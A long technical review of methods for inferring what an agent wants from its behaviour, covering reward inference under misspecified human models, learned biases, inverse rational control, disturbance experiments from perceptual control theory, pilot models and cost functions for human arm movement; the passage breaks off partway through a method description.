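1. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the model.
2. No model can predict the demonstrator's actions better, on average, than the demonstrator's own policy. The chosen θ can therefore beat the true one by at most D in average log probability.
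3. If the true θ is a distance x from the chosen one, the model's average log probability is lower there by at least cx²/2. So cx²/2 is at most D.

The third step requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem that breaks this condition, because going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

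The condition also explains why this result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward. If two rewards produce the same behaviour, moving from one to the other does not change the probability of any action, so c is zero. The condition therefore excludes potential shaping. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples depend on shaping, such as the amounts of 910 and −1000 that almost cancelled.

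### Grid worlds and lunar landers

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases behave as the favourable theorem predicts. In three grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed the agent was noisily optimal. In fact, the agent either underestimated its chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply.

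D and the error in the inferred value both grew as either bias grew, and small values of D always came with small errors. In one of the grid worlds, the same misjudgement about slipping caused a larger reward error than in the others, but it also changed the agent's behaviour more. A false belief's effect on behaviour is therefore a better guide to the error it causes than the size of the belief is.

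Hong and colleagues also prove that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the constant of proportionality is very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.90, their formula gives an upper bound of 1,200 on D. A model that guesses uniformly among five actions has a D of at most 1.6, so the bound is too loose to indicate the size of D in this case. It does show that D approaches zero as the two discount factors converge.

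They also used the computer game Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the steering. Again, the reward error rose with D, both for simulated pilots who misjudged the thrusters and for pilots who had not finished training.

Finally, they recorded ten people playing the game and trained a policy to copy them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then gave the observer a series of models that followed the copied policy with probability α and a nearly optimal policy otherwise. The reward error fell as α rose, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward. This is encouraging, but they improved the observer's model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to approximate. For an observer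 who has only recordings and a theory of human error, the reward error may not fall so smoothly.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on how dangerous a wrong model is. This is partly because Chan and colleagues compare the Boltzmann assumption with agents that may be strongly biased, while Hong and colleagues increase the bias gradually from zero. The measures also differ in that log loss, unlike squared distance, penalises confidence in a wrong answer.

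The constant c connects the two results. When behaviour varies a lot with the reward, the probability of the recorded actions falls sharply as the candidate reward moves away from the best-fitting one, so c is large. The driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves almost identically under all four rewards, so c is close to zero and even a slight error in the model could change the inferred reward a lot. A bias that makes behaviour more informative also makes the inference more robust, as long as the observer's model includes that bias at least approximately.

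An observer cannot check D directly, because calculating it requires the true reward. A good fit to the recorded actions, such as the observer's perfect predictions of the lunches of the man in the canteen, cannot replace this check, because the inferred reward may compensate for the error in the model.

### Learning what the demonstrator believes

Another option is to learn the missing part of the demonstrator model from data. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's mistaken beliefs about how actions affect the world. They use tasks whose rewards the observer already knows and look for beliefs under which the person's actions would be nearly optimal.

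Suppose an agent can stay in room A or try the door to room B, and chooses noisily with a temperature of one. The experimenter has made reaching B worth 4 more than staying in A. The agent tries the door 73% of the time, so it must think trying is worth 1 more than staying. It therefore believes the door opens one time in four, although it always opens.

The observer can now use this belief in a task with an unknown reward. If the agent again tries the door 73% of the time, an observer who assumes the agent knows how the door works will infer that B is worth 1 more than A. An observer who uses the learned belief will infer that B is worth 4 more. According to Hong and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues showed that explicitly learning the demonstrator's beliefs makes the inferred reward more accurate. The method requires tasks with known goals, and beliefs that carry over to the new task. If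 the agent finds out between tasks that the door always opens, using the previously learned belief will introduce an error.

### Learning the decision rule

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, taking in a task and a reward and producing a policy. Once the network has learned how the demonstrator plans, the observer can hold its weights fixed and search for the reward that makes it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in a new task.

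The network needs demonstrations from many similar tasks, and the demonstrator must plan in the same way in all of them. These conditions are not enough, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem any reward is compatible with the behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Shah and colleagues therefore either supplied the true rewards for some of the tasks or initialised the network as a nearly optimal planner. With known rewards, the network can learn a bias because it is trained on both what the demonstrator wanted and did. Starting from near-optimality is a weaker form of the usual assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, and it would not help with someone who is systematically very far from optimal.

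The improvement over the Boltzmann assumption was very limited. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network being a more brittle planner than an exact algorithm. Hong and colleagues take the result to show that learning general biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Modelling biases can still be useful, since the observer in Chan and colleagues' simulations benefited greatly from an exact model of the bias.

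### Catching fireflies

Inverse rational control tries to infer an agent's beliefs and rewards together, without relying on tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. It assumes that an animal acts optimally according to its own internal model of the task, which may be wrong. In the test task, a "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and the agent earns a reward if it stops close enough to where the firefly was. There are no landmarks, so the agent has to estimate its position from the apparent motion of the ground.

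Suppose an agent always stops short of the firefly. It may think it moves faster than it does, or it may be saving effort by stopping as soon as it is close enough for the reward. Stopping at 4 metres when the firefly is at 5 fits both explanations. When the firefly is at 10 metres, an agent that believes it moves 25% faster than it does will stop at 8, while one that stops a metre short to save effort will stop at 9. The observer can tell these explanations apart here because each has a specific, simple form.

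The 2020 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* describes the method in two stages. The first stage trains a family of simulated agents.

1. Choose a set of parameters for the internal model, including the rewards, how strongly the controls act and how noisy the senses are.
2. Let an agent practise the task with these parameters. It keeps a running estimate of its position, with a measure of its uncertainty, and acts on this estimate.
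3. Repeat with new parameters in every episode, and give the parameters to the neural networks as an input. The result is one policy that covers every agent in the family.

The second stage fits the family to a recorded agent.

1. Start with a guess at the agent's parameters.
2. Draw samples of what the agent may have sensed, given the recorded states and actions, and work out what it would have believed in each case.
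3. Calculate how probable these sensations and the recorded actions are under the guess, and adjust the parameters to raise that probability.
4. Return to step 2 until the parameters settle.

The observer needs to record only states and actions, and can train the family in advance to avoid repeated planning during the search. The estimated parameters closely matched the true ones for simulated agents. In the 2019 version, estimates of where an agent thought the firefly was also agreed well with the agent's actual beliefs over time. However, the parameters listed for that version's two tests are control gains and noise, so the tests are clearer evidence that the method recovers beliefs than that it recovers rewards.

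That version acknowledges that inferring rewards and beliefs together is ill-posed in general and depends on a sufficiently restricted model. If an animal is exploring, or sees the firefly as a threat, it falls outside the family of agents the method covers, but the method would still return the best-fitting agent from that family.

### Labelled examples instead of optimality

An observer with a short list of possible goals may not need a theory of how people pursue them. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who can go from home to a grocery shop in the north-east or to work in the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, but the person always takes the one that starts north through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only that people take a shortest route learns nothing about the destination, but one who knows this person's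 habits can tell that it is probably work.

GRAIL learns these habits by training a separate policy for each goal to imitate past trajectories for that goal. Given the start of a new trajectory, it compares the recorded actions with those each policy would have taken and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues tried training the policies with behavioural cloning (simple copying of actions), GAIL and AIRL. They use only the policy AIRL produces, not its reward.

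In a grid world version of the park example, all three recognised the goal every time after seeing 20 to 40% of the journey. A baseline method, which scores each goal by how well the actions fit a policy learned for that goal by reinforcement learning, stayed at about chance. In another test, the agents made unnecessary turns before every move. The table gives some of the F1 scores, which combine missed and false recognitions and reach 1 when there are no errors.

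| Behaviour | Possible goals | Share of journey seen | Optimality baseline | GRAIL, simple copying | GRAIL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary turns | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Unnecessary turns | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest paths | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Shortest paths | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The scores for the baseline and for simple copying varied widely between runs, so the small differences mean little. But the broad result makes sense, because knowing an agent's habits helps most when they differ from optimal behaviour, and assuming optimality works well when the agent does behave optimally.

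GRAIL still models the demonstrator, with one learned policy for each goal. Someone has to label the past trajectories with their goals, and the new trajectory must come from an agent with similar habits. Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recognise a goal outside its list and that they didn't test changes in the environment. If the park closed, a model of the person's habits would not show which way they would go.

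### Demonstrators with a known margin of error

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the decision rule with a limit on how badly each demonstrator can perform. For a demonstrator with limit ε, the observer keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's expected total is within ε of the best possible. With several demonstrators, the observer keeps only the rewards that meet this condition for every demonstrator. The rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 so that ε has a fixed meaning.

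Suppose there are three restaurants. One visitor always goes to A and another always goes to B, and the observer knows that each loses at most 0.1 in reward by not choosing the best. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C are consistent with both visitors' choices, and so are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 are not. The first visitor's choices alone would not rule out B being much worse than A, but the second visitor's do.

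Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and give conditions under which the set strictly shrinks. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small, then the optimal policy for the true reward is also nearly optimal under every remaining reward. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee without requiring a nearly optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators' limits are tight enough and their behaviour varied enough to exclude the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking-based methods keep a fixed error while the gap for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

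These guarantees require the limits to be correct. If the true rewards are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the visitor to B loses 0.3. An observer who sets the limit at 0.1 will discard the true reward, and observing more visitors will not correct the error. A very generous limit is safer but excludes few rewards. A good limit is hard to choose because it depends on how well the demonstrator does under the true reward, which the observer is still trying to find. A teacher's assessment or a test on a similar task might help. Equal rewards everywhere satisfy any limit, so the observer also needs a way to choose among the rewards that remain.

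### What replaces each assumption

| Method | What the observer no longer assumes | What the observer needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rough bias model, as in Chan and colleagues | Unbiased choices, apart from noise | The type of bias, and ideally its strength |
| Beliefs learned by Reddy and colleagues | Correct beliefs about the effects of actions | Tasks with known rewards, and beliefs that carry over |
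| Planner learned by Shah and colleagues | A particular decision rule | Many similar tasks, with some known rewards or a nearly optimal demonstrator |
| Inverse rational control | Correct beliefs about the task's parameters | A family of internal models that includes the agent's, and optimal action under that model |
| GRAIL | Optimal pursuit of a goal | Past trajectories with goal labels, and stable habits |
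| Reward sets of Kim and colleagues | An optimal demonstrator or a particular noise model | A correct limit on each demonstrator's loss |

Most of the simulated agents in these studies have one bias at a time, in a form the researchers specified. People have several at once, and Chan and colleagues point out that some of these may still be undiscovered. The simulations can show how much harm an observer does by ignoring a particular bias, but not which biases a particular person has. Researchers who study movement face a similar problem when they choose a noise model for real recordings.

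Testing these methods on people is harder, because neither what people do nor what they say gives an independent record of what they want. The experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the goal, as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad. But even then, a bored player may pursue a different goal, such as crashing to see what it looks like.

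## Disturbance experiments: finding what a system controls

An experimenter who suspects that a Lunar Lander player has lost interest in the landing pad can test this by pushing the spacecraft sideways. A player who still wants to land on the pad will steer back, while one who wants to see a crash may let the craft drift. Engineers usually run experiments like this to find the agent's control law, while psychologists who follow William Powers, a control engineer who turned to the study of behaviour, run them to find which variable the agent is holding steady.

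### Fitting a rule to a passive record

Suppose the bather in the shower follows the rule u = 10(r − T), where r is the temperature the bather wants at that moment, and the plumbing obeys T = u + d as before. An observer records the tap setting u and the water temperature T for a long time and fits a straight line that predicts u from T. The bather's rule never changes, but the slope of the line depends on how r and d varied during the recording.

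| What varies during the recording | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|
| Only the temperature of the main | −10 |
| Only the temperature the bather wants | +1 |
| Both, with the main varying about three times as much | 0 |

The observer recovers the bather's rule when only the water main varies. If only the bather's desired temperature varies, every reading satisfies T = u + d with the same d, so the line through the readings gives the tap setting that each temperature requires. This is the inverse of the plant, and a bather with a gain of 2 would produce the same line. When both vary, an attentive bather can look like someone who ignores the temperature.

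A known disturbance removes the confusion. Suppose the experimenter warms and cools the main on a schedule unrelated to the bather's wishes. For each degree added to the main, the shower warms by 1/11 of a degree and the bather turns the tap down by 10/11 of a unit. Changes in the bather's wishes average out over a long recording, so dividing the tap's average response by the shower's gives −10.

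The experimenter needs both responses, because the tap's response alone contains little information about the bather. Marken (2008), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, shows that when the gain is high, the action approaches r − d, which does not depend on the gain. A bather with a gain of 100 corrects errors ten times as hard as one with a gain of 10, but turns the tap 0.99 units per degree of disturbance, compared with 0.91 for the other.

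Where the disturbance enters also matters. In the earlier example of a quantity x that shrinks as e^(−2t), an observer who did not know how strongly the agent's action u affected x could not work out a and b in x′ = ax + bu. Pushing x does not help, because u stays proportional to x, but disturbing u directly does, because the two then vary separately.

### Causes without correlations

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2013) simulated a controller. In the shower example, it would turn the tap at a speed proportional to the error instead of setting it to a position. He kept the reference constant while the disturbance varied smoothly and randomly, and calculated the correlations after 1,000 simulated seconds.

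| Variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The variables that directly affect each other therefore look unrelated, while the two with no direct link look almost identical except for their sign.

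The output and the controlled variable are uncorrelated because the error is proportional to the output's rate of change. Over a long run, a quantity that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change, since each rise through a given value is eventually cancelled by a fall back through it. More data or a slightly different gain would not change this.

An observer who recorded the speed of the hand as well as the tap's position would see the connection. But Kennaway shows that in a simple electrical circuit with the same mathematical relation, the connection cannot be detected statistically from readings taken too far apart in time. Many methods of inferring causes from passive data rely on the assumption that causally linked variables correlate unless the causal graph implies otherwise. Kennaway argues that no version of this assumption can work for control systems, because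 their function is to remove the correlations these methods depend on.

This result also shows how IRL can go wrong. An observer who chose the features of a reward function by their correlation with the agent's actions would keep the temperature of the water main and discard that of the shower, which is the only one the bather cares about.

People produce the same pattern when they try to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes it about. In this task, Marken reports correlations of 0.03 between cursor and hand, 0.12 between disturbance and cursor, and 0.991 between disturbance and hand. When he repeated the same disturbance, the person's hand movements were nearly the same as before (a correlation of 0.97), although the cursor movements were quite different (0.03). The cursor could still have affected the hand despite the low correlation between them. In Kennaway's simulation, the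 error alone drives the output, yet their correlation is also close to zero.

### Pilots adapt to the vehicle

Aircraft designers need to know how pilots respond, because controlled flight depends on the pilot as well as the plane. *Manual control cybernetics*, a review by Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), describes the standard way to measure pilots' responses.

1. Show a trained person nothing but the current error, such as the distance between a marker and the centre of a screen, and give them a stick that moves the marker.
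2. Disturb the marker with a sum of sine waves at different frequencies. The sum looks random, so the person cannot anticipate it.
3. Record the error and the stick for a long time.
4. At each of the chosen frequencies, compare the wave in the stick's movement with the wave in the error. Their relative size and the lag between them, taken over all the frequencies, give the person's transfer function.
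5. Fit a formula to it. Engineers call whatever the formula leaves unexplained the "remnant", and usually ignore it.

Duane McRuer and his colleagues repeated such measurements with different simulated vehicles. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965) identifies "the enormously adaptive nature of the human pilot" in its abstract as the obstacle to a mathematical description. People changed their control law when the vehicle changed, but they did so in a regular way, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises.

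| What the stick sets | What the person adds, besides a delay |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's position | A lag, which smooths the response |
| Its speed | A simple gain, in proportion to the error |
| Its acceleration | A lead, which responds to how fast the error is changing |

In every case the person and the vehicle together behave in roughly the same way. McRuer's crossover model expresses this as

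H_p(jω)H_c(jω) = (ω_c/jω) e^(−jωτ),

where H_p and H_c are the transfer functions of the person and the vehicle, ω is the frequency, j is the square root of −1, and τ is the person's effective delay. In terms of time, the formula means that the error shrinks at a rate equal to ω_c times what the error was τ seconds ago. A larger ω_c removes errors faster, but the delay limits it. With a delay of a quarter of a second, ω_c has to stay below about 6.3 per second, or the corrections arrive so late that the swings grow.

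The formula holds near the crossover frequency ω_c, where a wave returns from its trip around the loop as large as it started. It is still used in work such as *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), which adds a mechanism that lets the simulated pilot adapt.

A control law identified in one vehicle therefore does not carry over to another. Suppose an observer finds that a person moves the stick in proportion to the error when the stick sets the vehicle's speed. If a robot copied that rule in a vehicle whose stick sets acceleration, any delay would make it swing ever more widely around the target. The person would instead start responding to the error's rate of change. An observer who knew the new vehicle and the crossover model could predict this change, because the error shrinks in roughly the same way in both vehicles.

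The same regularity is a problem for inverse optimal control. If the delay is negligible and ω_c is 2, the error shrinks as e^(−2t), as in the earlier example. There, the inferred weight on the error was 4 in a neutral plant (a = 0) but 3 in a plant with a = 1. The method would therefore infer different weights for a person who kept the loop exactly the same in both plants. Either people's weights change with the vehicle, or people are not minimising a fixed weighted sum of squared error and squared effort.

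The crossover model describes people who see only an unpredictable error, which Mulder and colleagues call the exception in manual control. Drivers, for example, see the road ahead and can steer before any error appears. Mulder and colleagues point out that infinitely many ways of weighting the view ahead would produce the same steering. Even when people see only the target and the vehicle's present position, the experimenter needs two independent disturbances, one on the target and one on the vehicle, to separate people's response to the target from their response to the error.

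### The NASA report of 1965

A year after Kalman published his theorem, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied inverse optimal control to human operators in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*. Other researchers had suggested that people optimise some internal criterion, and Obermayer and Muckler tried to calculate it from published models of people tracking a signal.

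1. They dropped the person's reaction delay from the model, because Kalman's method could not handle it, and assumed that it played no part in the person's attempt to optimise.
2. They divided the rest of the loop into a controller and a plant. When the task had no vehicle dynamics, the only plant left was the person's own sluggishness.
3. They fixed the weight on effort at one, set all cross terms to zero and solved the Riccati equation for the weights on the state variables.

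For an operator with gain K whose response settles at rate a, this gives a weight of K(K + 2a). This is the earlier formula, q = P² − 2aP, with the sign of a reversed because this plant settles when left alone.

If people had a fixed criterion, the weight should have stayed about the same. Obermayer and Muckler were encouraged by an earlier finding that people keep the product of gain and bandwidth roughly constant. But in their own results, the weight for the simplest models ranged from about 7 to about 507, depending on the signal the person was tracking. In more complicated models some weights were negative, which would mean the person preferred larger errors. All eight models from one set of experiments had a negative weight on the same state variable.

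Obermayer and Muckler considered their data inconclusive and did not take the negative weights as proof that people fail to optimise. The models that produced these weights left out responses to some state variables, and in one case adding a moderate response to the missing variable made the weights acceptable. The ban on cross terms may also have excluded cost functions that would have fitted the data. Obermayer and Muckler were more worried about the experiments, because the instructions only vaguely implied that people should minimise error. Each person was therefore free to decide how much effort to put into reducing it. In an earlier study of a simulated aircraft, for example, the operator controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch.

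### Cockroaches and electric fish

An experimenter cannot give an animal instructions, so has to start by guessing what it is doing. Cockroaches running in the dark follow walls by touch, with one antenna bent against the surface, and can make up to 25 turns a second when the wall is corrugated. *Feedback Control as a Framework for Understanding Tradeoffs in Biology* (Cowan, Ankaralı and colleagues, 2014) describes how biologists identified the control law. They filmed cockroaches as the wall turned, built a mechanical model of the running body, and combined it with various rules for converting antenna bending into a turn. The simplest rule that matched the real runs used both the cockroach's distance from the wall and the speed at which it was approaching. Recordings from the antennal nerve then showed that the nerve could carry both signals.

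The glass knifefish hides in tubes, and if an experimenter slides its tube back and forth, the fish swims with it. The fish senses its position in the tube by sight and through a weak electric field it generates. Moving the tube is a convenient disturbance because the experimenter can choose the movement freely and restrict the fish to a single line.

Cowan and colleagues find it unsatisfying to say that a cockroach "tries" to keep a certain distance from the wall, because this neither explains how the animal does so nor predicts how it will recover from a disturbance. They largely take the controlled variable for granted and look for the control law. Someone who wants to know the animal's goal needs instead to identify the controlled variable, which might be its distance from the wall or, for example, the angle at which its antenna bends.

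### The test for the controlled variable

Powers designed a procedure for this, known as the test for the controlled variable. The version that Marken gives has seven steps.

1. Propose a variable that the agent may be controlling.
2. Work out how a disturbance would change the variable if nothing were controlling it.
3. Apply the disturbance.
4. Watch the variable to see whether it changes as predicted.
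5. If it does, the agent is not controlling it. Go back to step 1 and propose another.
6. If it does not, the agent may be controlling it. Go back to step 3 and apply a different disturbance.
7. Continue until you can correctly predict the effects of several different disturbances.

In one of Marken's demonstrations, a computer varies one side of a rectangle and a person adjusts the other side to keep the rectangle's "size" constant. The person may be controlling either the area or the perimeter. If both sides start at 10 and the computer lengthens its side to 16, someone controlling the area will shorten the other side to 6.25 to keep the area at 100, while someone controlling the perimeter will shorten it to 4 to keep the perimeter at 40. The experimenter can easily tell these lengths apart. If the computer lengthened its side only to 11, the two lengths would be 9.09 and 9, and an unsteady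 hand could hide the difference.

Powers published his first tracking studies in 1978. According to *A perceptual control revolution?* (Mansell and Carey, 2015), his participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in a state such as "still" or "moving at a certain speed" while a computer disturbed it. The computer identified which variable a participant was controlling from how closely their actions opposed the disturbances to it.

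Controlled variables can be more abstract than a position. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, showed 16 students a shape that jumped around the screen. The students had to keep it a circle, keep it moving clockwise, or keep its size going from small to medium to large. Pressing the same button corrected a disturbance to any of the three. The finger movement therefore gave no clue to the goal, but an observer could identify the goal from which disturbances the student corrected.

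Prices can also act as disturbances. In another of Marken's demonstrations, a person buys bread and meat and tries to take in a fixed number of calories on a limited budget. Suppose she needs ten portions a week and has 16 to spend, and that bread costs 1 a portion and meat costs 3. If she buys as much meat as she can afford, she buys seven portions of bread and three of meat. When the price of bread rises to 1.50, she has to give up most of the meat and buy more than nine portions of bread. Her calorie intake stays the same, but an observer looking only at her bread purchases might conclude that she likes bread better when it is expensive.

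The test can also count against a well-supported hypothesis. Researchers who attached a camera to baseball fielders' shoulders found that the image of a fly ball followed a straight line, although the ball's path was curved. They concluded that fielders run in a way that keeps the line straight. Frisbees swerve in flight, which disturbs the image differently, and when dogs chased them the line was no longer straight. Marken thinks the researchers should then have rejected their hypothesis, but they described the new path as a series of straight segments. He proposes instead that fielders control the vertical speed of the image and its sideways displacement, and reports that a model based on this closely reproduced fielders' recorded runs. The Frisbee result is a problem for the original hypothesis, but using it against a theory of human fielders assumes that dogs and people catch things in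 the same way.

### The decaying motion under a constant push

The e^(−2t) example shows how this test differs from inverse optimal control. With a constant push d, the plant obeys x′ = ax + u + d. The agent's action is −(a + 2)x, so x′ = −2x + d whatever the value of a, and x comes to rest at d/2. An observer who sees only x learns nothing about a from the push. The observer has to compare this result with what the push would have done if nothing had opposed it.

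| a | Effect of the push if nothing opposes it | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | x settles at d/2 | No sign of control |
| −1 | x settles at d | Something halves the effect |
| 0 | x drifts at speed d without limit | Something controls x |
| 1 | x runs away faster and faster | Something controls x |
| 3 | x runs away faster still | Something controls x |

The observer therefore needs an environment model and a list of candidate variables, but no demonstrator model. With a = 3, an observer who assumed optimal control would find no cost of the form qx² + u², with q non-negative, that explains the agent's behaviour. The test still gives the right answer because it does not assume that the agent controls x optimally, or even sensibly.

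However, the test is as vulnerable as inverse optimal control to mistakes about the physics. If an observer expected the door with the spring closer to drift freely when pushed, they would still conclude that an agent was controlling it.

The test also reveals less than IRL tries to infer. It identifies the variable and, approximately, the value at which the agent holds it, but not how much effort the agent would spend on it or what it would give up for it. The test also can't always determine which value the agent wants, since it cannot tell apart the earlier bathers who want 38 and 36 degrees but have different tap habits.

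### Missing candidates and failed control

The experimenter chooses the candidate variables and may leave out the right one. Suppose a person is keeping the diagonal of the rectangle constant, but the experimenter has thought only of area and perimeter. If the computer lengthens its side from 10 to 12, the person shortens the other from 10 to about 7.5. The perimeter falls from 40 to 39, whereas it would have risen to 44 had the person done nothing, so it looks well controlled. A larger disturbance shows that it isn't. If the computer lengthens its side to 14, the person shortens the other to 2, and the perimeter drops to 32. Trying several disturbances, as the seventh step requires, can therefore show that every candidate is wrong, but the experimenter still has to think of the right one.

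When two variables almost always change together, the experimenter has to find a disturbance that affects only one of them. For example, a bather who keeps the water temperature steady also keeps the amount of steam on the mirror steady. Heating the mirror would clear the steam without changing the water temperature, and the bather would not respond, which shows that they are not controlling the steam. This disturbance is easy to arrange, but it may be impossible to find one that separates, say, a person's wish to be liked from their wish to avoid arguments.

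A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. When Marken and colleagues changed the picture every 50 milliseconds, the students could control the shape fairly well but had much more trouble with the direction of movement, and even more with the sequence of sizes. Control of the sequence improved significantly only when each picture lasted 450 milliseconds. At the fastest rate, an observer who did not know the instructions would have found little sign that anyone was controlling the sequence, although some students were trying to. Marken and colleagues also excluded two of the 16 students because they scored below chance on several trials. To conclude from such failures that an agent does not have a goal, the observer must assume that the agent is able to achieve it.

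Goals without a set point fit this approach poorly. For chess, Marken suggests control of the centre, protection of the king and development of the pieces as possible controlled variables. A player may care about all of these but will sacrifice any of them for checkmate, and "winning" has no steady value to defend during the game. Mansell and Carey describe Powers's answer, which is that control systems form a hierarchy in which higher systems set the reference values of lower ones. A tennis player's wish to win would then set changing targets for where the ball should go. This can describe the player, but it makes the test much harder to apply, because a variable whose reference keeps changing does not stay constant when the experimenter disturbs it.

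Active inference, which Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) review in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, also treats behaviour as a loop in which agents act to bring about preferred perceptions. But it describes an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over states instead of a single reference value, so the agent can be nearly indifferent within a range or prefer either of two separate states. An experimenter would have to disturb the agent from many starting points to map the whole distribution. The paper proposes ways of applying the theory to people's use of computers but reports no experiments to show that this would work in practice.

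Mansell and Carey list three practical requirements for the test: the setting must contain something relevant to the person's purposes, the experimenter must be able to apply disturbances or measure natural ones, and the measurements must not themselves disturb the person. The test can therefore be applied to some old recordings, if the natural disturbances were recorded too. If they were not, records from several environments can sometimes substitute for an intervention, but the observer then has to assume a decision rule again.

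### Independent evidence

Much of the published support for the test comes from people committed to Powers's broader theory, perceptual control theory. Marken co-authored many of these studies. Mansell and Carey, who also work within the theory, have asked whether it could start a revolution in psychology. They acknowledge that critics such as Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke have raised significant objections, but consider these largely answered. Most of the experiments also use simple tasks in which the experimenter told participants what to control. That is the right way to check a method, but it does not show how often the method would find a goal that nobody had assigned.

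Further support comes from a study by Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell at the University of Lethbridge of rats and cockroaches whose neighbours were trying to steal their food. They went through videos frame by frame and found that the animal with the food varied its movements but kept a minimum distance from the robber. Simulated animals that controlled this distance produced the same pattern. The robber supplied the disturbances, and the animals had chosen their own goal. The study is independent of the founders of Powers's theory, but not of the theory, because Pellis and Bell used it for their simulation.

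The engineers' experiments are independent of both and support the principle on which the test depends. McRuer and Krendel (1974), who had no stake in Powers's theory, describe in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* people controlling many kinds of simulated vehicles, including one that diverges when nobody steers it. The operators moved the stick differently from one vehicle to the next but kept correcting the error on the screen. However, these experiments did not search for an unknown goal, because the display and the instructions had already established the error as the thing to control.

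## Recorded human movement: fitting cost functions

An observer can usually tell when someone is reaching for a cup, but that goal does not determine the movement, because the shoulder, elbow and wrist can bring the hand to the cup in infinitely many ways. People's reaches are still very similar. When people move a hand between two points on a table, it travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. Many researchers took this regularity as a sign that the nervous system chooses the movement that minimises a cost function, and tried to infer that function. Arms also suit inverse optimal control because their mechanics are well understood and one person can make a hundred reaches in a session.

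### Rival costs for the same reach

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people move the hand as smoothly as possible. They measured smoothness by jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel when a driver brakes suddenly. For a hand at position (x, y) in a movement lasting T seconds, the cost is

C = ½ ∫₀ᵀ [(d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)²] dt.

If the hand has no speed or acceleration at either end of the movement, the path with the lowest C is a straight line. After a fraction s of the movement time, the hand has covered 10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵ of the distance. It reaches its top speed, 1.875 times the average, halfway through. The formula has no adjustable weights and gives the same prediction for a heavy arm as for a light one.

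The minimum-torque-change model of 1989 penalises rapid changes in the torques (turning forces) at the joints, so its predictions depend on the arm's mass. The minimum-variance model of 1998 is based on the finding that stronger commands to the muscles are noisier, and it selects the movement whose end points scatter least. In 2002 Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control, in which people choose the best command at each moment given where they think the hand is, rather than following a path fixed in advance. In this model, people correct an error only if it would affect the result.

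Minimum jerk, minimum torque change and minimum variance all predict nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed curves for reaches between two points on a horizontal surface. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that all three are acceptable given the variability of human movement. A researcher who tests only one will therefore find that it fits.

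### Reaching for a bar

Berret and colleagues designed a reaching task in which each candidate cost predicts a different endpoint and a differently curved path. They replaced the target point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres high, which participants could touch at any height. They seated 20 people in front of the bar, at 85% of arm's length, and had each person reach for it 20 times from each of five starting postures. Each time, the participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and touched it in one quick movement. Two small sticks held the wrist still.

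Most people kept to a preferred part of the bar for each posture. The height at which they touched it varied about three times as much as the distance they reached forwards. Optimal feedback control would predict such a difference, since an error in height does not make anyone miss the bar.

To find the cost, Berret and colleagues used a two-level method, the standard form of inverse optimal control for human movement.

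1. Build a model of the body. Theirs was an arm with two rigid segments moving in a vertical plane under gravity, with joint torques that can change only smoothly.
2. List the candidate costs, and guess a non-negative weight for each.
3. Solve the inner problem: for each starting posture, compute the movement to the bar with the lowest weighted total cost.
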